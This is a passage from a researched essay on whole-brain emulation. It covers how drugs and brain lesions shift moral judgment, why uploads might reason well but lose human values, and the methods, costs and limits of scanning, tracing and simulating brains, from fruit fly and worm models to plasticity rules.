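An emulation error is more likely to make some brain parts respond too strongly or too weakly than to remove them, so drugs are a closer comparison than brain damage. Crockett, Clark and colleagues (2010), in *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion*, gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin levels, as well as a placebo and atomoxetine, which acts on a different neuromodulator. According to NEJM Clinician, the study had 24 volunteers and used a double-blind crossover design, so each person served as their own comparison, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which treatment they had taken.

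People taking citalopram were more likely to judge harmful actions forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. They also rejected fewer unfair offers in the ultimatum game. Damage to the vmPFC has the opposite effects. Changes in people's aversion to harming others could explain all four results. Rejecting an offer costs the other player money, so someone with a stronger aversion to harm should both spare the man on the bridge and accept the unfair offer.

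Serotonin may adjust how strongly a person holds back when they expect something bad. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes experiments in which modestly lowering serotonin eliminated this hesitation. If serotonin does work this way, two brains with the same wiring could make different moral choices because one has more serotonin at its synapses.

The effect should not be exaggerated. *Normal Human Variation*, a paper on the ethics of enhancement, notes that the dilemmas were hypothetical, the victims were innocent, and people often disagree about the right answer. It would be rash to infer that someone on citalopram would hesitate to stop a terrorist. Still, the general point is supported by a follow-up study, *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015), which built on an earlier finding that most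 people are more averse to hurting others than to hurting themselves. According to *Neuromodulatory Systems and Their Interactions*, the study found that raising serotonin increased aversion to harm, while levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, made people less altruistic.

Dopamine drugs can have much larger effects on people with Parkinson's disease. Dopamine agonists, which mimic dopamine, relieve the movement symptoms, but their labels warn that some patients develop intense urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. The urges often fade when the patient takes less of the drug or stops. The drugs change what these patients want without changing what they know, and with little change to how their brains are wired. This evidence is limited, though, because Parkinson's itself destroys dopamine neurons, and most patients on these drugs never develop the urges.

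Frontotemporal dementia changes people more deeply, and permanently. It gradually destroys tissue in the frontal and temporal lobes. People with the behavioural form tend to lose empathy and become emotionally shallow, and like vmPFC patients, they more often approve of sacrificing one person to save others. The disease is poor evidence about which region matters because the damage is widespread, but it does show that a person can lose their character while much else about them remains.

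### What brains can tolerate

Still, a person's character can survive a great deal of change in the brain. Some people who lose large amounts of brain tissue to injury or surgery can still think and speak, and their families still recognise them as the same people. Even in healthy adults, synapses form and disappear, some within days or weeks, so kindness that lasts for months can't depend on keeping exactly the same set of synapses.

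The comparison groups in the lesion studies are more precise evidence of the same thing. In Koenigs's experiment, the 12 people with damage outside the main emotional regions judged the hard dilemmas much as healthy people did. In Gueguen's, the 21 people with damage elsewhere learned for a stranger at least as well as for no one. Even the vmPFC patients kept many of their values and still refused to abandon the baby.

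These findings are compatible because the pattern of an error matters more than its size. Scattered losses tend to average out like random noise, but an error shared by every serotonin synapse would not. Even a small loss can do great harm if it falls entirely within a valuation circuit.

A single percentage is a poor standard. A minimal brain emulation may lack a tenth of the neurons. That is about 40 times the share of the brain that Gueguen's patients had lost, and it could include Byrnes's whole steering subsystem. A better standard would set strict limits for the valuation circuits and neuromodulators and looser limits elsewhere.

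The reassuring evidence may overstate how well an upload would tolerate errors. Living brains are robust partly because their update rules let them rewire and relearn after damage, and a frozen emulation has no such rules. An upload that could learn might recover from some errors, but it would have had no time to do so when it first ran. Recovery can also be incomplete even after a long time. Gueguen's patients were still impaired at least two years after their injuries.

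Synapse turnover is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the brain replaces synapses through processes that evolved to keep it working. There is no reason to think scanning errors would preserve its function in the same way.

### Why the deep structures may be harder to copy

The researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that emulation errors will probably fall in the parts of the brain that matter most to a person's values. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he compares ways of producing people who are far better at solving hard problems, and judges that brain emulation carries a much higher risk of altering values than the other methods. He says subcortical structures are "especially value-laden" and have more varied physiology than the cortex. Each distinct kind of cell needs its own experiments before anyone can model it, so a project with limited time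 would understand the cortex before it understood the sources of motivation.

He adds that engineers would copy what they could, then fill the remaining gaps by trial and error until the model worked. Those details would then depend on what the engineers counted as working, whereas in a child they are settled by ordinary human development.

Cell atlases support the claim about variety. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023) measured gene activity in single cells and matched it to positions across the entire mouse brain. A disproportionate number of the distinct cell types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Hongkui Zeng, who worked on another mouse atlas, told The Scientist that her team had expected the rest of the brain to resemble the cortex but found it very different.

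In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) explain the pattern much as Byrnes would. A learning subsystem can grow by repeating the same module, while a steering subsystem needs special-purpose parts. Both also led the 2023 atlas project, so their review interprets that evidence rather than independently checking it.

The inference from variety to difficulty seems broadly sound, although two cell types with different gene activity may behave almost identically in a circuit. The claim that subcortical structures are especially important to a person's values has less direct support from human studies. The vmPFC is part of the cortex, and in Byrnes's scheme even the amygdala belongs to the learning subsystem. The human evidence for the deep structures comes mostly from drugs that act on serotonin and dopamine, since the neurons that release these chemicals lie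 mainly in the brainstem and midbrain. Lesion studies of these structures would be hard to run because brainstem damage so often kills people or leaves them unconscious.

### Clever without caring

If the cortex is the easiest part to emulate, a project might emulate it well while its emulations of the hypothalamus and brainstem are still crude. The resulting upload could reason like the original person but not care about the same things.

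Ordinary engineering would tend to push a project this way. Engineers would fix faults in a model's reasoning sooner than faults in its emotions, because it is easier to tell whether the model can solve an equation than whether it gets angry at the right moments. Byrnes also argues that general intelligence needs only a few innate drives, perhaps curiosity and a tendency to attend to faces and speech. Sympathy, guilt and loyalty aren't among them. Engineers could therefore debug their model until it was brilliant without getting sympathy right.

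The neuroscientist and entrepreneur Jeff Hawkins, whose views Byrnes discusses, says the cortex learns a model of the world but has no goals of its own, so a cortex alone is about as dangerous as a map. Byrnes accepts something close to this but says nobody plans to run a cortex alone. Anyone who wants the system to do anything must connect it to some source of reward. A project without a faithful copy of the hypothalamus would have to improvise a substitute, whose drives might be nothing like a person's.

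How badly this would go is uncertain. An adult's cortex and striatum contain decades of learned attachments and moral habits, including any Thought Assessors, and a good scan might capture them. The Iowa evidence suggests that basic rules can survive later damage to the brain areas that helped a person learn them. An upload with poor steering might therefore behave decently at first and change only as the wrong rewards retrained it. That is less alarming than a born sociopath, but the fault would be harder to notice because the upload, like Koenigs's patients, could explain exactly why cruelty is wrong.

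In either case, the main argument for trusting uploads would no longer apply. People expect an upload to have human values because it has everything that produces those values in a human, but an accurate copy of the cortex with improvised drives would be missing part of that.

### The reply from shared parts and individual wiring

The brain parts that are hardest to model may also be the ones that differ least from person to person. If genes specify most of the steering subsystem, its cell types and rules should be broadly the same in everyone. Differences in people's values, such as in their loyalties, beliefs and moral habits, would then be mostly learned, and on the conventional view synapses store most learning. A scan that recorded the synapses would therefore capture these differences. Researchers could work out the shared rules once, from animals and many human donors, and use them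 in every upload.

Byrnes is pessimistic about copying a brain without understanding it, but he gives a reason to think the shared part is manageable. Humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and these must build the whole body as well as the brain. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, he infers that the brain's design has at most hundreds or perhaps a few thousand distinct functional components. Understanding them all would be a huge but finite research programme.

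Researchers may also know little about this because of where they have looked. In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne criticise existing wiring maps for leaving out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* argues that such maps would help more with understanding the brain's motivation system than its learning algorithms. If so, a project that mapped the hypothalamus and brainstem first could avoid the cortex-first danger, or at least reduce it.

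This reply is persuasive about human motives in general but less so about a particular person's. People differ in their innate social drives, as Byrnes's own example of sociopaths shows, so a standard hypothalamus might make an unusually compassionate person average. That loss might be acceptable for a project that wants decent decision-makers.

Wyeth hopes that a group of uploads would enforce norms on one another. This could fail if they all ran on the same faulty model of the hypothalamus, because they might all stop caring about the same thing, and then nobody would be inclined to object.

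## Why is it so hard to scan a human brain in enough detail?

A useful scan needs very fine detail over a very large volume. A microscope must resolve features about 15 nanometres across to tell synapses apart, and a human brain contains about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue. Drugs can apparently change moral choices without changing the wiring, so the scan should also record some chemistry, such as which receptors each synapse has. Nobody has yet made such a scan of even a mouse brain.

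The work has five stages: preserving the brain, slicing or swelling it, photographing it, tracing the neurons and correcting the tracing.

### Preserving the brain

Brain cells start to break down when their blood supply stops. Technicians can prevent this by pumping a chemical fixative through the blood vessels to lock the proteins in place. They routinely begin before death in laboratory animals, but with people they legally have to wait until the person is declared dead.

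In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies in the hope of reviving them later. They asked how long a cooled brain would last before it became impossible, even with future technology, to trace 95% of its synapses back to the right cells. Most respondents thought the chance of this would reach 50% between a few hours and a few days after cardiac arrest. The answers rose most steeply between 12 and 24 hours.

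These are educated guesses about the structure of the tissue only. Pumping in the fixative becomes harder much sooner, so practitioners try to start within ten minutes. Even then, they named inadequate preservation as one of the three most likely ways for current practice to fail, along with being too far from the patient and carrying out the procedure badly.

The survey also found that 17 of the 21 practitioners who gave a standard answer agreed with the conventional view that long-term memories depend mainly on connections and synaptic strengths rather than on molecular details. The same number would accept traceable wiring in a preserved brain as good evidence that the information behind a person's identity and most long-term memories had survived. Four said that no such measurement could convince them.

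McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are probably more optimistic than scientists in general. Their questions were also about memory and identity, so the answers may not apply to values. A preserved brain could keep its memories in its wiring but lose information about the receptors that affect how strongly the person avoids harming others.

### Electron microscopes and swollen tissue

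Electron microscopes can show details a few nanometres across, enough to follow the brain's thinnest fibres, but they show very little chemistry. The main complaint in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which Pulse Augur attributes to the LessWrong user djbinder, is that different receptor proteins look the same under an electron microscope. Technicians can tag particular proteins, but only one or two in each section.

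Light microscopes are much better at showing the brain's chemistry, because technicians can attach fluorescent dyes to antibodies that stick to particular proteins. But an ordinary light microscope can't separate features closer than about 200 to 300 nanometres, and many fibres are thinner than that. Expansion microscopy gets around this by enlarging the tissue.

*Light-microscopy-based connectomic reconstruction of mammalian brain tissue* (Tavakoli, Lyudchik and colleagues, 2025) describes LICONN, a method of expanding brain tissue that works well enough to trace densely packed neurons. The researchers pump fixative and a gel ingredient through a mouse's blood vessels, then slice the brain. They anchor its proteins to a gel that forms inside the tissue, and use heat and chemicals to break the mechanical links that hold the tissue together. The gel absorbs water and swells about fourfold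 in each direction. A second gel keeps it from shrinking back, and a third expands it again, to about 16 times its original width. After a dye stains all the proteins, an ordinary light microscope can resolve details that were originally about 20 nanometres apart sideways and 50 nanometres apart in depth.

The researchers tested the method on mice in which a few neurons carried a fluorescent marker. Two people who couldn't see the marker traced those neurons from the general stain alone. They took a wrong path in one of 37 stretches of axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. They found 259 of 289 spines, the small bumps on dendrites where many synapses sit. These results are impressive, but the axon stretches totalled less than a millimetre, and one mistake is too few to predict the error rate for axons that run for centimetres.

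Expansion microscopes can distinguish four to six kinds of protein at a time, and up to about 20 if technicians wash and restain the tissue. This is a strong reason to prefer them to electron microscopes if the goal is to preserve a person's values. They still can't recover everything, because chemical fixation changes the shape of the fluid-filled space between cells, and some neuromodulators spread through that space.

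### Why scanning destroys the brain

Electron microscopy requires thin slices of dead tissue, and expansion breaks the tissue apart and replaces its mechanical structure with gel.

Methods that work on living brains are too coarse or too shallow. Functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, can resolve features of about 100 micrometres at best, over 6,000 times too large in each direction. MRI can't use smaller pixels because the signal from each one becomes too weak to separate from the noise. Two-photon microscopes, which use a laser to make tissue glow, can resolve about one micrometre but can image only a millimetre deep because brain tissue scatters light.

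Djbinder adds that a finished map would contain about two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data, and a scanner would have to get at least that much out of a living head. No known physical channel could carry that much data without damaging the tissue. Non-destructive scanning may still be possible, but nobody has proposed a practical way to do it.

X-rays are the most plausible way to avoid cutting the brain into thin slices, because they can pass through much thicker pieces of tissue. The brain would still have to be dead and preserved. The method is also at an early stage. *A First Step for Expansion X-Ray Microscopy* (2026) describes the first X-ray images of cells inside expanded tissue, which show the cell bodies but not the fibres between them.

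### Tracing and proofreading

The microscope produces a stack of images in which each neuron appears as thousands of separate outlines. Software has to work out which outlines belong to the same neuron. A common kind, called a flood-filling network, starts from a point inside a neuron and spreads outward until it reaches what it classifies as the membrane.

Software that traces neurons through brain images can mistakenly split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Merges are probably worse for an upload, since they create connections the person never had. In a cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting such mistakes. At that rate, correcting a whole brain of 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, equivalent to 150 million people working full time for a year.

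AI has made proofreading much faster. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by Max Schons, Google's tracing tool PATHFINDER can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. Proofreading a whole human brain at that speed would still take about 18 billion hours. But proofreading depends on software more than any other part of the pipeline does, so it should keep improving as AI does. Djbinder expects sufficiently capable AI to eliminate the problem.

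Protein barcodes could also help. E11 Bio, a nonprofit research organisation, gets neurons to carry different combinations of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies reveal. Neurons with different combinations show up in different colours, so software can match two fragments of the same cell even where it can't follow the fibre between them. Twenty markers, each either present or absent, would give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. That is far fewer than the neurons in a brain but might be enough to tell most neighbouring neurons apart.

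The drawback is that living neurons have to make the markers, so a person who wanted a barcoded scan would need something like gene therapy throughout the brain before death. This would be a serious medical procedure, and any neurons it missed would have no barcode.

### What researchers have mapped

Researchers have finished complete maps only for very small nervous systems.

| Nervous system | Neurons | Connections | Progress |
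|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, a roundworm | 302 | Several thousand | Complete since the 1980s |
| Larval fruit fly brain | 3,016 | 548,000 | Complete in 2023 |
| Adult female fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | Complete in 2024 |
| Adult male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | 166,691 | About 125 million between proofread neurons | Complete in 2026 |
| Larval zebrafish brain | About 100,000 | No final count | Imaged and traced, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 |
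| Mouse brain | About 70 million | About 1 trillion | Pieces of up to about a cubic millimetre |
| Human brain | 86 billion | About 170 trillion | About a cubic millimetre of cortex |

The larval fly's numbers come from Live Science's *1st complete map of an insect's brain contains 3,016 neurons*. The FlyWire consortium mapped the adult female's brain, and Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain* gives the number of connections.

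The largest complete wiring map so far covers the central nervous system of a male fruit fly. Berg, Beckett and colleagues published it in September in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). Their preprint, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (2025), describes the work. Seven electron microscopes ran for 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres, and proofreading took about 44 person-years.

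Even this map is complete only in its neurons. Software detected 312 million connections, but just 40.1% of them, about 125 million, join two proofread neurons. About 18% of the detected connections were false, and the software missed about 19% of the real ones. The map is good enough for studying how flies work, because researchers can compare the same cell types across several flies and notice anything odd. An upload's builders couldn't check one person's learned attachments this way, because those may depend on synapses that nobody else has.

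Fish will probably come next. In September 2026, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, the fly researchers were aiming to map larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, another small fish. Mapping a mouse brain would be a much larger step, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain.

### How long would a human brain take?

Djbinder estimates the time from LICONN's measured speed, which matches the figures that Tavakoli and colleagues report. They imaged about 0.001 cubic millimetres in 6.5 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so one microscope running continuously would cover

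0.001 × 8,760 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 1.35 cubic millimetres a year.

At that speed, scanning 1.2 million cubic millimetres would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years, or 90,000 microscopes running for ten years.

Faster optics could greatly reduce this. Light-sheet microscopes, which illuminate a whole plane of tissue at once, already record data 56 times faster. Dividing by 56 gives about 16,000 microscope-years, and at $250,000 each, the 16,000 microscopes needed to finish in one year would cost $4 billion. But these microscopes don't yet resolve enough detail to trace every neuron, and nobody has combined them with tissue prepared as LICONN requires. So 16,000 microscope-years is a reasonable engineering target that nobody has reached.

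djbinder estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost about $100 billion. The estimate is based on the claim that 20 microscopes "took roughly four years" to scan a mouse brain. No such scan has been completed, and djbinder acknowledges elsewhere in the memo that a mouse connectome doesn't exist. The four-year figure resembles a 2023 projection by the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, which Asimov Press describes as 20 microscopes running for about five years. Using five years instead of four raises the human estimate to 240,000 microscope-years, so the mistake doesn't change the conclusion much.

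The other inputs also deserve checking, because an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the memo's appendices. Sixteenfold expansion would make a one-millimetre block of tissue 1.6 centimetres on a side, but one appendix gives 16 centimetres. The blocks in preparation at any one time would therefore fill about 26 litres, not 26 cubic metres, and the laboratory could be far smaller than the appendix implies.

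The number of synapses is also uncertain. Djbinder uses 170 trillion, while the review *Revealing the Synaptic Hodology of Mammalian Neural Circuits With Multiscale Neurocartography* gives 1,000 trillion. The larger number would make the finished map about six times bigger, but it wouldn't affect the imaging time, which depends on the volume of tissue.

Storage is expensive but manageable. At one byte for every cube of tissue ten nanometres wide, the raw images would take up about 1.2 zettabytes, or over a trillion gigabytes. Multiplying Wellcome's estimate of 500 petabytes for a mouse brain by 2,400 gives the same figure. If engineers could compress the images a hundredfold, keeping them in commercial cloud storage for a year would cost roughly $2.4 billion. They could delete most of the images once they had the map, but doing so before they knew whether the upload worked would be risky.

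The total cost is harder to estimate. Schons thinks recent advances could bring the cost of a complete mouse brain map down to about $100 million over five years, from billions of dollars in the Wellcome estimate. Multiplying that by 2,400 gives $240 billion for a human brain, compared with djbinder's estimate of $4 billion for microscopes. The true cost is probably between the two, because a project on that scale would surely find savings, while the $4 billion leaves out proofreading, storage and labour and depends on optics that don't exist yet.

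### Choosing what to record

All these estimates assume a single pass over the tissue. Djbinder notes that time and cost rise in proportion to the number of staining rounds. If an upload required imaging 40 kinds of protein, and a microscope could distinguish five at a time, the project would need eight passes and about 130,000 microscope-years, even with the faster optics. The gel would also have to survive more rounds of staining than it can now, because the present limit is about 20 proteins.

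A project could save time by scanning some regions more closely than others. The hypothalamus is one of the structures most likely to affect a person's motives, but it makes up only about 0.3% of the brain's volume, so ten extra passes to help preserve its details would add about 3% to the imaging. Scanning selected regions more closely wouldn't be enough to capture the effects of serotonin or dopamine, because neurons throughout the brain have receptors for them.

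Software could also predict where proteins are, which would avoid staining for each one. Tavakoli and colleagues trained software to infer the locations of two synaptic proteins from the general stain. If this worked for receptors, it could replace many rounds of staining. But a model that slightly underestimated one serotonin receptor would probably do so throughout the brain, and errors in the same direction are the most likely to change an upload's values. An antibody that sticks poorly to its target would cause the same problem.

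Researchers may not be able to correct such errors by measuring again, because scanning destroys the brain. If they later learned that an unrecorded protein was essential, they might be able to restain gel they had kept, but they couldn't recover anything the preparation had washed away. Djbinder therefore recommends first scanning at least one whole mouse brain, and preferably many, and checking that each scan contains enough information to build a working model. This would add months or years to the project, but without it the method would first be tested on a person.

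## What does it take to make a scanned brain run and learn?

To run a scanned brain, engineers need its forward dynamics, the quick responses of neurons to their inputs. For the upload to learn, they also need its update rules and a computer that can apply both. Researchers know the most about forward dynamics, and their best whole-brain example is the fruit fly.

### A fly brain built from its wiring

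In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an early version of the FlyWire map into a working model of 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as a leaky integrate-and-fire unit, one of the simplest models of a spiking cell. Incoming signals push the cell's voltage up or down, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting level. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires and its voltage resets.

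Two equations describe neuron *i*:

d*v*ᵢ/d*t* = (*g*ᵢ − (*v*ᵢ − *V*₀)) / *T*

d*g*ᵢ/d*t* = −*g*ᵢ / *τ*

Here *v*ᵢ is the voltage, *V*₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and *g*ᵢ is the combined effect of recent incoming spikes. This effect fades over about 5 milliseconds (*τ*), while the membrane takes about 20 milliseconds to respond (*T*). When another neuron *j* fires, *g*ᵢ jumps 1.8 milliseconds later by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from *j* to *i*, upward if *j* excites other cells and downward if it inhibits them. The threshold is −45 millivolts.

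Solving these equations shows that one spike through one synapse raises the voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts. A resting neuron needs a rise of 7 millivolts to fire, so a single spike could make it fire only by arriving through about 160 synapses at once.

The map supplied the synapse counts, and earlier work on flies supplied the voltages and time constants. Software predicted each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images, and this determined whether the model treated the neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. The researchers tuned only one number, the 0.275 millivolts. They chose it so that strong activity in the sugar-sensing neurons would drive a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube, at about 80% of its maximum rate.

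Everything else in the model is an assumption. It ignores the shapes of neurons and the gap junctions that join some cells directly. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. It has no neuromodulation and treats neurons that release dopamine or serotonin as ordinary excitatory cells.

The model still did well when the researchers tested it in living flies, mainly with optogenetics, which uses light to switch genetically engineered neurons on or off. They switched on 106 cell types in the brain's feeding area, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 did. It had predicted that the other 95 would not, but four did. Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could check were right.

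That figure makes the model look somewhat better than it is. Most of the 106 cell types did nothing, so someone who guessed "nothing" every time would have scored 87% on that part. Excluding that part, the model's accuracy was 84%.

A test on grooming is more impressive because its result would be hard to guess from the direct connections alone. Two groups of sensory neurons in the antenna connect directly to the same grooming neuron, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The specific connection strengths in the map also matter. Sugar activated the proboscis neuron in every simulation using the real map, but in only one out of 100 when the researchers shuffled the connection strengths.

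The model's failures mostly came from its assumptions. Its resting neurons are silent, so a cell that works by quieting an inhibitory cell has no effect. The model was also wrong about a cell type called Usnea, which seems to signal with neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that can drift beyond the synapse. Blocking a gene that cells need to make neuropeptides had the same effect on flies as silencing Usnea.

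The model treats every neuron that releases glutamate as inhibitory, although glutamate can excite or inhibit cells in flies. When the researchers made these neurons excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. A wrong rule for one neurotransmitter could likewise remove an aversion from an uploaded brain.

Each simulation lasted one second, and no connections changed. The model is good evidence that wiring and simple rules can explain quick reflexes, but it was not meant to explain how a fly learns what to like.

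### Why the wiring isn't enough

The roundworm *C. elegans* should be the easiest animal to emulate. White and colleagues published its wiring map in 1986, and researchers have since made about ten more. Forty years later, nobody has faithfully emulated the worm.

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how signals travel between the worm's neurons. They engineered worms whose neurons glow when active and can be stimulated with light. They held the worms still and stimulated one neuron every 30 seconds while recording the others. Using 113 worms, they tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, the second neuron responded to stimulation of the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

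They compared the results with a model built from the wiring map. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger real ones, but overall the model was less accurate than guessing the average response every time. The researchers then let the model choose the best strength and sign for every known connection. The fit improved but was still poor, so the model was missing more than the strengths and signs of those connections.

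Some signals don't use the wiring. A neuron called RID has few outgoing connections, yet stimulating it activated three kinds of neuron that the model predicted would not respond. The responses shrank or vanished in mutant worms that can't release neuropeptides normally. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way, and some of these signals arrived in less than a second.

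This weakens the argument that fast thought must depend entirely on membranes and synapses. But a worm's head is tiny, and Randi and colleagues note that diffusion may be slower or weaker over the distances in a mammal's brain, so the effect could matter less in people.

Neuropeptides also don't explain most of the mismatch, because the wiring predicted the mutants' responses poorly too. Some of the remaining error may come from the model's assumptions about timing, and some may come from the genetic changes, which made the worms much less active than normal.

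Researchers are starting to map this chemical signalling. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on anatomy, gene activity and neuropeptide-receptor binding into a draft network. The network is dense, and several of its main hubs are little-studied neurons. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet includes neuropeptides.

Watching a brain more closely wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Many different sets of connection strengths can produce the same activity, so a model can match every recording and still work differently from the animal, which shows up only when something unusual happens. Stimulating individual neurons helps because it forces the brain into states it wouldn't reach by itself. Randi's measurements predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did, and other teams can use them to test their models.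 For example, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* stimulated its simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi's map.

Nobody could do this for every neuron in a living person. The usual proposal is to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply those lessons to a human scan. One encouraging result came in 2021, when Holler and colleagues found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one area of mouse cortex. A scan that also recorded receptors might let researchers predict more. But the approach assumes that the lessons carry over from animals to people, and researchers haven't yet made it work even for a whole worm.

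### What the best worm model can do

The most advanced worm model is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than two micrometres long. It also includes 14 types of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. The simulated worm has 96 muscles and moves through simulated fluid. Its senses send signals to the brain, the brain drives the muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. It zigzags towards food much as a real worm does.

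The modelled neurons are less certain than this detail suggests. Zanichelli and colleagues report that Zhao's team checked five neurons against electrical recordings and inferred the settings of the rest from cells with similar functions. Zhao's team then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. This kind of fitting can find the wrong mechanism. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm as a model of one kind of behaviour, not a complete digital twin.

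BAAIWorm can't learn because its synapses never change. *A Biophysically Detailed C. elegans Circuit as a Task-Agnostic Dynamical Core* (2026) describes a later project in which a robot controlled through BAAIWorm's brain learned from demonstrations. All the learning took place in artificial networks that translated camera images into worm sensations and worm activity into robot movements, but someone who saw only the robot might think the worm brain had learned.

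### From spikes to lasting memories

Forward dynamics are the best understood part of the problem. In 1952 Hodgkin and Huxley explained how a neuron fires, using an equation of the form

*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *g*Na(*V* − *E*Na) − *g*K(*V* − *E*K) − *g*L(*V* − *E*L).

*C* measures how much charge the membrane stores, *V* is its voltage and *I* is the incoming current. The remaining terms are the currents through sodium channels, potassium channels and a general leak. In each of these terms, *g* measures how open the channels are and *E* is the voltage at which the current would stop. A rise in voltage opens sodium channels, which raises the voltage further and produces the spike. Potassium channels then open and bring the voltage back down.

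The main uncertainty is how much detail each simulated neuron needs. A neuron modeled as a single point with one voltage can't represent separate calculations in different branches of the cell. Dividing the model into two to five compartments may be enough in many cases, but nobody knows whether that is true throughout the human brain.

Synapses change temporarily with use, over hundreds of milliseconds to a few seconds. The Tsodyks-Markram model gives each synapse a limited supply of transmitter. If each spike releases half of what remains, a second spike soon afterwards has only half the effect of the first. The supply then recovers. The model fits many experiments well and takes little compute.

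Long-term plasticity, which lasts from minutes to hours or longer, is much less well understood. In one common rule, based on the timing of spikes, a synapse strengthens if a signal arrives a few tens of milliseconds before the receiving neuron fires and weakens if it arrives just after. This rule fails when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts, so researchers have added rules based on groups of spikes or on the amount of calcium entering the cell. These newer rules fit the laboratory experiments that inspired them, but it is unknown whether they work for the irregular activity of a living brain.

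Long-lasting memories require cells to make new proteins, which depends on gene activity, hormones and sleep. Standard plasticity models have no inputs for these. Researchers also mostly can't follow in detail how synapses turn over across days and weeks, let alone predict which ones will survive.

### Why a frozen emulation couldn't deliberate for long

A frozen emulation, even one with short-term plasticity, might behave plausibly only for seconds or minutes. After that, it would have trouble remembering what it was doing.

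Severe amnesia gives some idea of what a frozen emulation, which runs but can't learn, would be like. Henry Molaison, who lost most of both hippocampi in an operation in 1953, could hold a sensible conversation but forgot it within minutes. He could still improve at skills such as tracing a shape in a mirror, because other parts of his brain could learn, but a frozen emulation couldn't improve even at those.

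Someone deciding whether to support a war might spend weeks reading, arguing and noticing which objections still bother her. A copy of her brain that couldn't learn could give only her first reaction.

The copy could write notes to itself, as some people with amnesia do. By reading its earlier conclusions, it might work through a long argument in short steps. That could be enough for checking a proof or a budget. It would work much less well for reasoning about values, because the copy would read that an objection had moved it but no longer feel moved. It would also have to reread its notes each time, and it could absorb only a few minutes' worth.

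Adding the wrong update rules could be worse than adding none. Benzodiazepines, a class of anti-anxiety drugs, and lack of sleep both impair memory formation, though neither changes the basic way neurons fire. An upload with slightly faulty rules would probably wake up coherent and recognisable, then change over weeks as someone might on a long course of the wrong drug. Larger faults could push it into states that no living brain can reach.

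### How researchers might learn the update rules

Slow changes are hard to measure because researchers would have to watch the same synapses for days inside an intact brain. A detailed scan can't do this because it destroys the tissue. Neurons in a dish can be easier to follow, but they lack the sleep, hormones and natural activity that affect learning in a person. Sensors for chemical signals are also limited. Zanichelli and colleagues count validated sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides.

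Inferring the rules from brain scans of living people seems hopeless for now. Each measurement averages the activity of thousands or millions of neurons, and many different rules could produce the same average.

A more direct method would be to grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them in a known way, preserve them at a chosen time and measure how their molecules have changed. The cells take one to three months to mature. Each measurement might cost $30 to $100 and would capture only one moment, because preserving a neuron kills it.

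The total depends on how many measurements the rules require. If there are 3,000 types of neuron, and researchers test each with ten neuromodulators separately, ten patterns of stimulation and four waiting times, they need 1.2 million measurements. A programme of about that size would cost on the order of $100 million. But neuromodulators may affect one another. Testing every combination of the ten, with each one present or absent, would mean 1,024 chemical conditions instead of ten, and about 120 million measurements. That might cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the most optimistic estimate for the microscopes needed to scan a human brain.

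Researchers could instead simulate a synapse's molecules. In 2025 Bartol and colleagues simulated ten seconds of one chemical process in a single dendritic spine, which took about 2,400 hours of processor time. Learning involves many such processes over minutes or hours. A useful simulation might therefore cost between $20,000 and $2 million, even if programmers adapted the software for faster chips.

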